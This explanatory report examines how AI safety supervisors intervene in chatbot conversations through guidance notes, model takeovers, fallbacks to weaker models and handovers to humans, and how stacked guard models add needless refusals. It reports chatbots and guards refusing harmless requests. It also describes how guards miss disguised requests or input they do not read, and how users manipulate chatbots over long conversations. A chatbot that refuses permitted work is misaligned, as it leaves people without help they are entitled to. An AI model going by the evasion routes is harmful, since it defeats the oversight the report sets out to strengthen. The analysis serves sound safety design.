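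The chatbot's response also depends on how the supervisor words the note. The chatbot can weigh the evidence if the supervisor writes that the user "may be asking about an overdose", but it will probably send a crisis message if the supervisor states this as fact. If the supervisor tells the chatbot to refuse, a false alarm leaves the user without an answer, just as a block would, and takes longer.

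A false alarm can also do harm outside the chat when the note leads to an action there. In LiveKit's design, the agent receives an instruction to file a report about the driver when a caller reports harassment. If the observer misreads a complaint about loud music as harassment, a driver who harassed nobody could face an investigation. The caller might never know about the report, so nobody in the conversation could correct the mistake.

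### Why a weaker chatbot limits guidance

When a stronger model rewrites a reply or takes over the conversation, the user gets that model's answer, but with guidance the user still gets the chatbot's. A better supervisor will detect more harm and write clearer notes, but the chatbot has to turn those notes into a safe answer. If it does so only half the time, raising the supervisor's sensitivity from 80% to 95% increases the share of harm prevented from 40% to 47.5%. Blocking every harmful reply the supervisor detects would increase that share from 80% to 95%.

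Suppose the health chatbot follows the note and asks the woman which medicine she takes, and she types the name. The chatbot now has to tell her what to do about a missed dose of that medicine, which the note didn't cover. A small model that lacks this knowledge may guess, and its second answer could be as dangerous as the first.

More specific notes help. LiveKit recommends naming the exact tool the agent should use, because an instruction like "handle this appropriately" is less reliable. For the woman, the supervisor could include the rule for her medicine and a pharmacist's phone number. But the more detail it includes, the closer it comes to writing the reply itself, and the chatbot can still copy the advice wrongly.

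Guidance also works poorly on a chatbot that a user has manipulated. If the user has spent forty messages coaxing it into playing a doctor who ignores the rules, a single note has to outweigh all of that text, including the chatbot's own replies in character. If a new model takes over, the software could give it a summary or only the last question instead of the whole conversation.

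## Taking over the conversation

In a takeover, another model or a person writes the reply, so the chatbot doesn't need to be able to follow guidance. The best replacement depends on who could be harmed. The woman with the blood pressure tablets may be harmed, so she needs a model that is more careful or better informed than the health chatbot. Someone who asks how to make a virus spread faster may harm other people, so the supervisor should hand his request to a model that knows less. Sometimes the right replacement is a person, such as a pharmacist who can check the woman's prescription.

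### The terms of the handover

The developer has to decide how much of the conversation to pass on. The whole transcript would include the woman's mention of a kidney problem twenty messages ago. But it would also include anything a user wrote to manipulate the first chatbot, and that may work on the new model too. If the new model receives only her last message, she has to explain everything again. A summary is a compromise, though it could leave out the kidney problem. Long transcripts also cost more, because the new model can't reuse the first one's processing and has to process the conversation from the beginning.

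The switch can last for one message or for the rest of the conversation. Suppose a user in distress sends ten messages that each need a careful reply, and the supervisor has an 80% chance of detecting each one, independently of the others. If each detection switches only one reply, the original chatbot will answer two of the ten messages on average. If the first detection switches the rest of the conversation, the expected number falls to

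$$\sum_{t=1}^{10}0.2^{t}\approx 0.25.$$

The lasting switch is much worse for harmless users. The last column of the table covers a harmless conversation of 50 messages, with a false positive rate of 1% per message. (These figures are invented.)

| Length of the switch | Risky messages left to the original chatbot, out of 10 | Harmless messages switched by mistake, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| One message | 2 | 0.5 |
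| Rest of the conversation | 0.25 | 11 |

In practice, a lasting switch protects people less than this, because a supervisor that misses one indirect cry for help will probably miss the next.

The original chatbot may need to return after a takeover. The software can bring it back automatically, the user can choose it again, or it can resume when a human worker closes the case. The transcript then includes replies the chatbot didn't write, which it may contradict. If the message that caused the takeover is still in the transcript, the supervisor may react to it again.

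### OpenAI's safety routing

OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2, 2025) that a reasoning model would take over a conversation when ChatGPT detected signs of acute distress, whichever model the user had picked. Reasoning models work through a problem before answering. In OpenAI's tests, they followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

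According to Lex's *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, users discovered on September 27 that the switching had begun, when data from the app showed that some messages were going to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed the next day that OpenAI was testing a safety routing system. He said that the system switched models one message at a time and only temporarily, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked (quoted in Willison, 2025).

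Turley described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", which covers far more than acute distress. The Decoder reports that Lex found that harmless emotional or personal messages went to the stricter model, as did questions about the chatbot's own persona. Paying subscribers were particularly annoyed. Nield notes in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that they couldn't turn the switching off or easily see when it happened. One user called the menu for choosing a model "basically UI theater".

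Even a good detector would have switched many harmless messages. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, a router that caught 80% of those messages and mistakenly switched 1% of the others would switch about 400 messages correctly and 10,000 by mistake in every million. OpenAI acknowledged that it had to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations.

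If the supervisor switches models by mistake, the user still gets an answer, but the change can be unpleasant for someone who has been confiding in a chatbot with a familiar manner. Many users had found GPT-5 cold compared with GPT-4o, an older model known for its warmth. A man who mentions that his dog has died might get one reply in a different voice and the next in the old one, with no explanation for either change.

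The switch probably made replies safer for users of GPT-4o. OpenAI had mental health experts compare GPT-4o's answers with those of an updated GPT-5 in deliberately difficult conversations. GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesirable answers about self-harm and suicide, 42% fewer to people emotionally reliant on the chatbot, and 39% fewer in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems.

These are OpenAI's own figures, and they compare two models rather than ChatGPT with and without routing. The experts agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Still, the figures suggest that some of the people who objected to being switched away from GPT-4o for a message were getting a better answer. This kind of takeover has limits, though, as the replacement still gave about half as many undesirable answers as GPT-4o.

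### The end of routing for free users

OpenAI soon changed which model took over. According to its *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), an update on October 3, 2025 made GPT-5 Instant, a fast model, as good as the reasoning model at responding to people in distress. The router then began sending sensitive conversations to GPT-5 Instant when the user had chosen automatic selection or a non-reasoning model. This shortened the wait, which matters because a reasoning model can take minutes to answer and someone in distress may give up.

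On December 11, OpenAI removed automatic switching for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan. In its release notes, OpenAI said this was "to maximize choice", since these users would get GPT-5.2 Instant by default but could still select reasoning themselves. The notice covers difficult questions and doesn't mention distress. However, The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that the change also ended the safety switching, and that OpenAI justified this by citing GPT-5.2 Instant's better scores on safety benchmarks.

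OpenAI's argument is reasonable if the scores reflect real conversations. Since October, the router had been sending people in distress to GPT-5 Instant. Once a newer version of Instant became the default for free users, a takeover would have replaced one fast model with another much like it.

OpenAI may have had other reasons. The Decoder, drawing on reporting by WIRED, cites a source who said the slow reasoning models had reduced ChatGPT's daily users. These models also cost more to run. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the router raised the use of reasoning from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. OpenAI told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the standard chat, and that it might bring the router back for free users when the technology improved.

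Free users now have to select reasoning themselves, so the default model has to handle distress without a takeover. The situation on paid plans is less clear. The router initially stayed for Plus and Pro subscribers. According to Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI made automatic selection an optional setting, "Auto-switch to Thinking", in March 2026. That setting is meant for complex tasks, and in describing it, OpenAI doesn't say whether distress can still trigger a separate switch. The complaints about losing GPT-4o for a message no longer apply, because OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

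OpenAI has since worked on making the chatbot itself more careful. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates that help ChatGPT notice risk that emerges gradually. If the model already talking to the user can respond well, the conversation stays in the same voice and the user doesn't have to wait for another model.

### Giving a risky request to a weaker model

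A weaker model can take over even if it is no wiser than the original, because it can't help much with the dangerous part of the request. This is useful when harmless and harmful requests look alike. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request to isolate a toxin could therefore come from a drug developer or a poisoner. A weaker model can give the drug developer some help without giving the poisoner the best help available.

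The benefit depends on the gap between the two models. Let $U$ be the amount of help that the stronger model would give a malicious user, $u$ the amount that the weaker one would give, and $s$ the supervisor's sensitivity. With a fallback, the average amount of help is

$$(1-s)U+su.$$

In an invented example with $U=10$, $u=3$ and $s=0.9$, this is 3.7, a reduction of 63%. A block would reduce it by 90%. But if the weaker model is also sold to the public, the malicious user could send it a blocked request directly and get the same help. Blocking then protects the public little more than a fallback does, and it leaves harmless users without an answer.

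OpenAI used this kind of takeover for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Its developer guide *Cyber Safety* explains that automated monitors looked for suspicious cybersecurity activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable in that field. At first, users saw a notice of the switch only in a test version of OpenAI's command-line tool. The checks also applied to whole accounts, so a developer whose work looked suspicious could lose access to the stronger model until she joined a programme for verified users. OpenAI planned to move to checking individual requests in most cases.

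OpenAI later gave users more control. For some GPT-5.6 requests about biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI tells the user that extra checks may take time and that she can retry with a faster, less capable model. If she waits, the response continues once the check finds it safe, according to the help page *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*. If the check doesn't find it safe, she may get no answer.

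Anthropic made automatic fallback a standard part of Claude when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The company said at the time that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback. For biology, it had set the classifier to block almost every query, including many that were almost certainly harmless. Anthropic expected this to frustrate people with legitimate questions, but the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it improved the classifier.

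In August, Anthropic announced a more precise version of the classifier. The company had rewritten its rules for which biology requests are dangerous, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new data. In Anthropic's own testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Users should now see far fewer when they ask about lab results or symptoms, or study biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional drug development unless Anthropic gives the researcher special access.

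The 85% drop applies only to biology, but the earlier 5% also included other subjects, so the two figures aren't enough to estimate how many sessions now involve a fallback. If biology had caused half of all fallbacks, for instance, the update would have reduced the total by about 43%. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and risky research requests, but it doesn't say how many more it misses. Part of the drop could therefore come from missing more of these requests, although most of it probably comes from no longer flagging ordinary health questions.

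### Anthropic's rules for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5

Under the current rules for Anthropic's Opus models, which model counts as "less capable" depends on the subject. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains which model takes over in each case.

| Type of request | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity, such as writing exploits | Opus 4.8 takes over | Opus 4.8 takes over |
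| Risky biology, such as virology or toxicology | No fallback | Opus 5 takes over |
| Some work on building frontier language models | No fallback | Opus 5 takes over |
| Extracting the model's hidden reasoning | Blocked | Blocked |

Opus 5 is therefore weak enough to take over a biology question from Opus 5.5, but too strong to take over a request to write an exploit. As older models improve, a developer has to go back more generations to find a safe replacement, so users with harmless requests lose more capability when the replacement takes over.

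When a fallback happens in Claude's apps, the user sees a notice, and a label on the reply identifies the model that wrote it. The weaker model stays selected for the rest of the conversation. The user can switch back at any time, but the request that caused the fallback may trigger the classifier again, so Anthropic suggests editing it first. The weaker model has its own safeguards and may also refuse the request.

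The classifiers check everything that Claude reads, including web search results, files and memories of earlier chats. If a student uploads her virology notes and asks Opus 5.5 to correct the spelling, the notes could trigger a fallback to Opus 5 even though her request is harmless. Opus 5 can correct spelling well, so she may not mind at first. But if she then asks for help with a difficult statistics problem, the weaker model will answer unless she switches back.

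A user can turn off automatic switching in the settings, but the safeguard stays on. A request that would have caused a switch pauses the conversation instead, and the user can then edit the message or choose to send it to a weaker model. This suits people who would rather rephrase a question than get a worse answer they didn't choose.

A fallback can also cost extra. If a classifier for biology, frontier model development or reasoning extraction stops a request before Claude has written anything, Anthropic still charges for the request. The company says this discourages coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and its false positive rates are lowest in these categories. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests stopped at that stage. In every category, it charges separately for the weaker model's reply, but gives a credit towards the cost of processing the conversation again. A biologist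 whose harmless question is blocked by mistake may therefore pay for both the refusal and the weaker model's answer.

Developers who build their own apps on Claude have to set up fallbacks themselves. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, they can accept Anthropic's recommended replacement for each category or list up to three models to try in order. For about an hour after a fallback, the service normally sends further messages in the same conversation straight to the model that answered. This avoids running the stronger model only to get another refusal, but it also means that the weaker model answers harmless follow-up questions.

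The new model may lack some context even when it receives the whole conversation. For example, most of the models that could replace Fable 5 can't read its hidden reasoning, so the service removes it. In a long project, the replacement can see which plan Fable 5 recommended, but not the alternatives it privately considered and rejected. The handover can also fail completely. If the replacement is overloaded, as it might be on a busy evening, the service returns a refusal, which has the same effect as a block.

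### Taking over halfway through a reply

When a reply is streamed, the user may have read the first few words before the takeover. On Anthropic's developer service, a weaker model can continue a streamed reply from where the stronger one stopped. It receives the visible text but not the stronger model's hidden reasoning, and a marker in the data shows the app where the models switched. If the app isn't streaming, the service discards the unfinished text and the weaker model starts the reply over.

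Continuing the response makes sense if the first half is harmless. It is riskier if the stronger model has already explained the hard part of a dangerous procedure, because the weaker model could then complete steps it wouldn't have worked out alone. The weaker model's own safeguards might still stop it, but starting the response over is safer.

When a stronger model takes over from a weaker one, it may have to correct what the user has just read. *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests such corrections in a system for smartwatches and smart glasses. A tiny model on the device writes the first few words immediately, and a much larger model on a remote server continues the sentence. The system is meant to hide the delay, not to prevent harm, but as in a safety takeover, the larger model can't take back words that are already on the screen.

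The researchers had to tell the larger model explicitly to continue the text. Without that instruction, it would tend to treat the opening as a finished message and reply to it. They also gave it three ways to recover from a bad opening:

- Explicit correction starts with the word "Correction:" and states the right answer.
- Natural recovery uses a bridging sentence of up to twelve words to steer away from the mistake.
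- Humorous recovery treats the mistake as a deliberate detour.

The larger model had to correct 3.7% of four-word openings, 8.4% of eight-word openings and 16.4% of sixteen-word openings. Stopping a bad reply early therefore leaves less to repair and shows the user less of it. Almost every safety takeover would need a correction, though, because the supervisor steps in only when something looks wrong.

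Fifteen people then compared ordinary replies written by the two models together with replies written by the larger model alone. They had no preference in 49% of comparisons, preferred the joint reply in 28% and the larger model's in 23%. A switch between models doesn't have to be noticeable, at least when it happens after eight words. When the opening was wrong, the participants liked natural recovery most and explicit correction least.

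For the woman with the tablets, explicit correction is probably the safest method, though it is the least popular. If she has already read "yes, two should be fine", a natural recovery might continue "though with blood pressure tablets it's often better to wait". She could easily read that as a mild preference and take both. "Correction: don't take two tablets tonight" is clumsier but much harder to misunderstand. Cheng and colleagues measured which reply people preferred, not which one they understood or would act on, and they recommend explicit correction when the stakes are high.

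### Handing over to a person

A person can do things that a model usually can't. A pharmacist with access to the woman's records could identify her tablet, notice that it interacts with another medicine she takes, and ring her doctor in the morning. A counsellor can ask someone who is suicidal whether anyone is with them, and stay in contact until a friend arrives.

There is little direct evidence on how well taking over works as a safety measure. The study of human takeover in Alibaba's customer service didn't test whether a person can take over from a chatbot in a crisis. ChatGPT mostly refers people to help instead, by giving them a crisis line or involving someone they trust. A referral is cheaper, but the user has to make the call and explain everything again, and some people who would keep typing to a counsellor won't call one.

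The main obstacle to having humans take over is the number of users who would need them. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million weekly users would have 150,000 such users a week. If each needed half an hour with a counsellor, and each counsellor could spend 25 hours a week in conversation, the service would need 3,000 counsellors. False alarms and the need to cover nights and many languages would raise that number. A health service with a few thousand patients could manage much more easily, especially if it already employs a pharmacist.

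A counsellor may not be free immediately, so the chatbot shouldn't leave before one arrives. If a suicidal man reads that a counsellor is coming and then nothing happens for twenty minutes, he may feel more alone than before. The chatbot could stay with him under the supervisor's guidance, tell him how long the wait is, and give him a crisis line in case he can't wait.

The user should usually have a choice too. Some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't a person, and a stranger who has read the whole chat and suddenly joins it could frighten them away. The service could ask the man whether he wants to talk to a counsellor and what it may pass on. If he agrees, a short summary would save him from repeating painful details and let the counsellor start quickly, while the full transcript could stay available in case the summary missed something. Asking first also makes a false alarm much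 less serious, since a novelist can decline. But some people in real danger will decline as well, and the chatbot will then have to continue as carefully as it can.

Once the person has finished, the chatbot needs a record of what they and the user agreed. If the pharmacist told the woman to skip tonight's tablet and take the next one at the usual time, the transcript should include a note of those instructions. Otherwise, if she asks the chatbot at bedtime whether she has remembered them correctly, it might repeat its original bad advice.

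## How refusals add up when safeguards are stacked

The man whose doctor doubled his dose yesterday gets an answer only if the input check passes his question, the chatbot doesn't refuse it, and the output check passes the draft. Each of these three safeguards may rarely make a mistake, but one mistake is enough to leave him without an answer. Stacked over-refusal is the combined effect of these mistakes on people who asked for nothing harmful.

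### The combined rate

Let $p_i$ be the share of harmless requests that safeguard $i$ wrongly refuses. A harmless request gets past that safeguard with probability $1-p_i$. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of getting past all $n$ safeguards is the product of these probabilities, so the share of harmless requests refused is

$$P = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

Suppose the chatbot wrongly refuses 3% of harmless requests, and the input and output checks wrongly refuse 2% each. (These figures are invented.) Together they refuse

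$$1-0.97\times 0.98\times 0.98\approx 6.8\%.$$

Each check makes fewer mistakes than the chatbot, but adding both more than doubles the number of people who get no answer.

Each extra layer risks more needless refusals, even when it adds no protection. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an invented system with independent layers, in which an input check and an output check together wrongly block 4.9% of legitimate requests. Neither check stops users from retrieving documents they have no right to see, because that requires access controls on the documents themselves.

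### When the mistakes overlap

Safeguards rarely make mistakes independently of one another. If the checks refuse only harmless requests that the chatbot would have refused anyway, the total stays at 3%. If no two safeguards refuse the same harmless request, the total is 7%. In general, the combined rate lies between the largest single rate and the sum of all the rates. The 6.8% figure, which assumes independence, is close to the top of this range, so a real system will probably refuse somewhat fewer harmless requests than the formula predicts.

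Safeguards tend to make the same mistakes because developers build them from similar models and data. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the origins of 18 guard models. Eight started from a version of Alibaba's Qwen, and six were trained partly on HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preferences. If a shared collection labels most talk of doubled doses as dangerous, two guards trained on it will probably both stop the man's question.

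Overlap weakens protection, though. Two checks that each detect 80% of harmful requests would together detect 96% if their misses were independent, but only 80% if they missed the same requests. A second check that closely resembles the first will annoy few additional users and catch little additional harm.

The formula can also count the chatbot's own refusals twice. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) counts a false refusal whenever a harmless prompt gets no answer, whichever component is responsible. On 100 harmless prompts, the unprotected chatbot refused 8%. Adding either a guard model or a probe that reads the chatbot's internal activations raised the rate to 26%. From these two rates, the formula gives 45% for the guard and probe together. But both rates include the chatbot's own 8%, so the guard and probe can add at most 18 points each, and the true total must be between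 26% and 44%.

The most reliable way to measure the combined refusal rate is to send harmless requests through the complete system and count how many go unanswered. SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra this way, so its figure of nearly 5% doesn't depend on an assumption about how much the safeguards' refusals overlap.

### Refusals over a whole conversation

A low rate per message can still affect many conversations. If a system wrongly refuses 0.5% of harmless messages, independently each time, the chance of at least one refusal in a conversation of 20 messages is

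$$1-0.995^{20}\approx 9.5\%.$$

At the 6.8% rate of the three-layer system, it would be about 76%.

Mistakes aren't spread evenly across users either. Suppose that nine users in ten have 0.1% of their messages wrongly refused, while the tenth, perhaps a nurse or a crime novelist, has 4.1% refused. The average is still 0.5%. Over 20 messages, about 2% of the first group would be wrongly refused at least once, compared with 57% of the second. A developer who looks only at the average could easily miss how often the product fails the second group.

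The same message can also cause several refusals. Say an input check wrongly blocks the woman's question about taking two blood pressure tablets, so she gives up and asks when the nearest pharmacy closes. If the check rereads the whole conversation each time, the tablet question may cause it to block this one too. With a 40% chance of that on every later turn, an average of four of her next ten messages would be refused, compared with one in 200 at a rate of 0.5%. Anthropic's advice to edit a message that caused a fallback before switching back is meant to avoid these repeated refusals.

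The developer could remove the blocked message from what the check reads. This would help the woman but also hide evidence from a supervisor looking for harm that builds up gradually. It is probably better to keep the message and record that a second check found it harmless.

A fallback can also lead to a second refusal, because the weaker model has its own safeguards. Suppose a check wrongly flags 100 of 10,000 harmless requests and sends them to a weaker model. If that model and its checks refused them at the 6.8% rate for typical harmless requests, only about seven users would get no answer. But one classifier has already flagged these requests as dangerous, so the second system will probably refuse more of them. If it refuses 30%, 30 users will wait for two systems and get no answer, which is still far fewer than the 100 that blocking would have refused.

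### How often guard models are wrong

A false positive rate of 2% is optimistic for many downloadable guard models. Wu and colleagues tested 18 guards in English and Chinese on prompts, on the reasoning that chatbots write before they answer, and on final responses. PolyGuard-8B had one of the best balances between false positives and misses on prompts, but it wrongly flagged 9.1% of the harmless ones and missed 9.6% of the harmful ones. YuFeng-XGuard-8B had the best balance on final responses, with a false positive rate of 14.8% there and 15.8% on reasoning.

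If a developer used PolyGuard as the input check and YuFeng-XGuard as the output check, and their mistakes were independent, the two checks would together stop 22.5% of harmless exchanges. That is far too high for any chatbot, but the rate in everyday traffic could differ, because many of the responses tested came from harmful prompts or from chatbots whose refusals the researchers had deliberately suppressed. Three language models also decided most of the labels by majority vote, so some apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels.

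The choice of harmless test prompts can affect the false positive rate more than the choice of guard. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents LR-Guard, which compares a safe and an unsafe reading of a prompt before it decides. A version trained on the WildGuardMix dataset wrongly flagged 4.0% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which sound dangerous, such as a pupil asking how not to bomb a test. The same version wrongly flagged 40.1% of the harmless prompts in another dataset, AEGIS2.0, while a version trained on AEGIS2.0 wrongly flagged 16.5% of them. Datasets define "unsafe" differently, so part of the 40.1% may reflect disagreement about the rules.

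Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, tested guards on 100 ordinary harmless prompts and 100 harmless prompts chosen to look dangerous. Both sets came from OR-Bench, which *HE-Guardrail* (2026) describes as a benchmark designed to test for over-refusal, so even the ordinary prompts may be harder than real traffic. In a separate test, *HE-Guardrail* found that Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts.

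| Guard | Harmless text | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-8B | Prompts, Wu and colleagues | 9.1% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | Final responses, Wu and colleagues | 14.8% |
| LR-Guard | XSTest | 4.0% |
| LR-Guard | AEGIS2.0 | 40.1% |
| Llama Guard | Two mixed sets, *HE-Guardrail* | 1.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | OR-Bench, ordinary / hard | 1% / 10% |
| WildGuard | OR-Bench, ordinary / hard | 13% / 78% |

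Llama Guard 3 looks much better than WildGuard here, but it detected only 81 of 100 plainly written harmful requests, while WildGuard detected all 100. A developer who needs a combined false positive rate below 1% can't get it by stacking guards like these and letting any one of them refuse a request.

### Checks on inputs and checks on outputs

*Safe Responses Matter* (Li and Zhan, 2026) argues that checks on inputs are the main cause of over-refusal. An input check runs before the chatbot answers, so it has to treat a risky-looking request as if the answer will be harmful. But many of these requests get a safe response, because the chatbot refuses, gives a warning or correctly treats the question as innocent.

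Their alternative, OutGuard, uses the chatbot's internal states while it generates a response to predict whether the response will be harmful. It has a separate classifier for each of several layers of the chatbot's network and combines their predictions by vote. Each classifier gives more weight to the tokens that matter most, since a few words can make a long response harmful.

Li and Zhan compared OutGuard with other guards on two chatbots that can read images, LLaVA 1.6 and Qwen 3.5. One of the other guards, LoD, has an original version that checks inputs and a second version that Li and Zhan retrained on OutGuard's training data to check outputs. ProGuard also checks outputs.

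| Guard | Safe responses wrongly stopped (LLaVA / Qwen) | XSTest prompts wrongly refused (LLaVA / Qwen) |
|---|---|---|
| LoD, judging inputs | 63% / 64% | 88% / 100% |
| LoD, retrained to judge outputs | 11% / 13% | 71% / 100% |
| ProGuard | 65% / 69% | 78% / 78% |
| OutGuard | 7% / 6% | 58% / 63% |

The improvement in LoD is the best evidence for the argument, because the underlying detector stayed the same. But the retrained version was also trained on examples like those in the main test, which may explain part of the gain. On unfamiliar data, the retrained LoD wrongly stopped 28% of safe responses on LLaVA and 44% on Qwen, and OutGuard's rates rose to 21% and 26%.

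Li and Zhan also treat a chatbot's refusal as a safe response. When an input check blocks a harmful request that the chatbot would have refused, the block counts against the check, even though the user gets a refusal either way. This overstates how much input checks affect users with harmless requests. The XSTest results avoid this problem because all the prompts used are harmless, and OutGuard still refused more than half of them.

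ProGuard's results show that checking the output isn't enough by itself. LR-Guard judges only the prompt and had a false positive rate of 4.0% on the text version of XSTest. Li and Zhan added generated images to the prompts and used different chatbots, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, a well-trained input check can recognise many innocent questions. An output check involves less guessing, because it can read the answer.

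### How much of the refusing the guard does

A developer who adds a guard and sees the system refuse nearly every harmful request may overestimate how much the guard contributed. The chatbot is itself trained to refuse harmful requests, so it would have refused some of them without the guard.

Zhang and colleagues counted the guard's blocks separately from the chatbot's own refusals. When a guard detected harm in the input, it replaced the chatbot's response with a fixed message, so the researchers could count blocks by searching for that exact message. They used an AI judge to count the chatbot's refusals among the requests the guard let through. Their main test put WildGuard in front of two open-weight chatbots, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B, with 100 harmful requests in each condition.

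The guard's share of the refusals depended on what it could read:

- When the request arrived in a part of the input that the guard doesn't read, it blocked nothing, so its share was 0%.
- When it read disguised requests as the user had sent them, it blocked 28 to 30 and the chatbot refused another 34 to 44, which gave the guard a share of 41% to 45%.
- When the researchers showed it the plain request behind the disguise, it blocked 98 and its share was 99%.

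The last condition can't occur in a real product, because a guard doesn't receive a plain copy of a disguised request. Zhang and colleagues warn that a test that supplies the plain copy will make the guard look much stronger than it is.

These shares show which component refused, but not what the chatbot would have done without the guard, so Zhang and colleagues also ran the chatbots unprotected. The table gives the results per 100 harmful requests, with a range where they tried two kinds of disguise.

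| Chatbot and request | Blocked by WildGuard | Harmful answers without it | Harmful answers with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B, plain | 100 | 5 | 0 |
| Pixtral-12B, plain | 100 | 45 | 0 |
| InternVL3-8B, disguised | 28 to 30 | 39 to 57 | 25 to 48 |
| Pixtral-12B, disguised | 28 to 30 | 51 to 60 | 31 to 44 |

WildGuard blocked all 100 plain requests on both models. On InternVL3, 95 of them wouldn't have produced a harmful answer anyway, so the blocks prevented only 5. On Pixtral, they prevented 45. When the requests were disguised, harmful answers fell by only about a third to two thirds of the number of blocks, and for one of the four combinations the drop was too small to rule out chance.

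A guard's value therefore depends on the chatbot behind it. Suppose InternVL3 received 100,000 requests, of which 100 were plainly harmful. At these rates, WildGuard would prevent about five harmful answers and block about 13,000 harmless requests. Everyday requests are probably easier to classify than those from OR-Bench, but even a tenth of that false positive rate would mean about 1,300 needless refusals to prevent five harmful answers. A developer should test the chatbot alone before adding another layer that can refuse.

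### Which actions add refusals

The formula counts only layers that refuse, and a supervisor has other options.

| Action | Does a false alarm add a refusal? | Can it undo a refusal by the chatbot? |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | No, unless a reviewer restricts the account | No |
| Block | Yes | No |
| Rewrite | Only if the new text is a refusal or fails its check | Yes, if the rewriter can answer the question |
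| Guidance injection | Only if the note leads the chatbot to refuse | Sometimes |
| Takeover | Only if the replacement or its safeguards refuse | Yes |

Changing the actions can reduce refusals without making any detector more accurate. In the original example, suppose the input check only flags suspicious messages, and the output check sends guidance instead of blocking. If one in ten unnecessary notes leads to a refusal, the output check's contribution falls from 2% to 0.2%, and the total is

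$$1-0.97\times 0.998\approx 3.2\%.$$

Almost all the remaining refusals come from the chatbot itself. In return, the system prevents less harm than before.

### One final decision-maker

Where blocking is necessary, the developer can still stop each layer from refusing on its own by having the layers send their results to one component that makes the decision. The simplest version is a vote. The table uses the original three layers and assumes that each also detects 80% of harmful requests and that their mistakes are independent.

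| Rule | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Any one layer can refuse | 6.8% | 99.2% |
| Two of the three must agree | 0.16% | 89.6% |
| All three must agree | 0.001% | 51.2% |

Requiring two votes removes nearly all the needless refusals, but the share of harmful requests that get through rises from 0.8% to 10.4%.

Voting works best when the safeguards make different mistakes, which is hard to achieve if they were all trained on the same data. If their mistakes overlap as much as possible, all three layers misjudge the same 2% of harmless requests, so requiring two votes only reduces needless refusals from 3% to 2%.

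A more capable supervisor could instead read the conversation whenever any layer raises an alarm. If it correctly dismissed 80% of the false alarms, the 6.8% would fall to about 1.4%. It would also dismiss some correct alarms, and a crash or manipulation by a user would affect every decision. Anthropic's cascades follow a similar principle.

### Shared context between layers

Layers often refuse needlessly because each receives only part of the conversation. The man may have mentioned his new prescription five messages ago. If the output check receives only his latest question and the draft, it may block the draft because of the doubled dose. Giving every layer the relevant history, including any earlier decision that a message was harmless, should prevent some of these mistakes.

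Extra context can also lead a guard to a wrong verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guards on 6,795 harmful queries, with and without five harmless Wikipedia passages added. The passages changed the verdict on the query in 10.9% of cases on average, ranging from 3% to 24% across the guards, although they should have made no difference. About 72% of those changes replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one. When the guards judged responses instead, 8.4% of verdicts changed. Verdicts on harmless queries changed too, but the headline figures don't include them.

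A single passage caused many of the changes, and adding more made only a modest difference. Asking the guards to reason harder or telling them about the extra context helped only slightly. A developer should therefore pass on a few relevant facts rather than everything.

Sharing facts between checks is also safer than sharing verdicts. The output check can reach its own verdict from "The user says his doctor doubled the dose yesterday", though the claim may be false. If the input check instead passes along "possible overdose attempt", the output check may simply repeat that verdict. The layers then make the same mistakes, and the second loses much of its value.

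### Overturning a needless refusal

Neither remedy helps when the chatbot itself refuses, because there is no answer to let through. A supervisor can treat the refusal as a draft and decide whether it was necessary. If the chatbot told the man it couldn't discuss medication, the supervisor could add a note that he is asking about a new prescription and needs general information. If the chatbot refused again, another model could take over.

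WildGuard and PolyGuard, two existing guards, both check whether a request is harmful and whether the response is a refusal. Together, these verdicts can identify refusals of harmless requests, which are candidates for overturning.

Suppose a chatbot gets 100,000 requests, 100 of them harmful. It correctly refuses 90 of the harmful requests and wrongly refuses 3% of the harmless ones, or about 3,000. A supervisor with the error rates PolyGuard had on prompts in Wu and colleagues' test would overturn roughly 2,700 of the needless refusals and 9 of the correct ones, or one correct refusal for every 300 or so needless ones.

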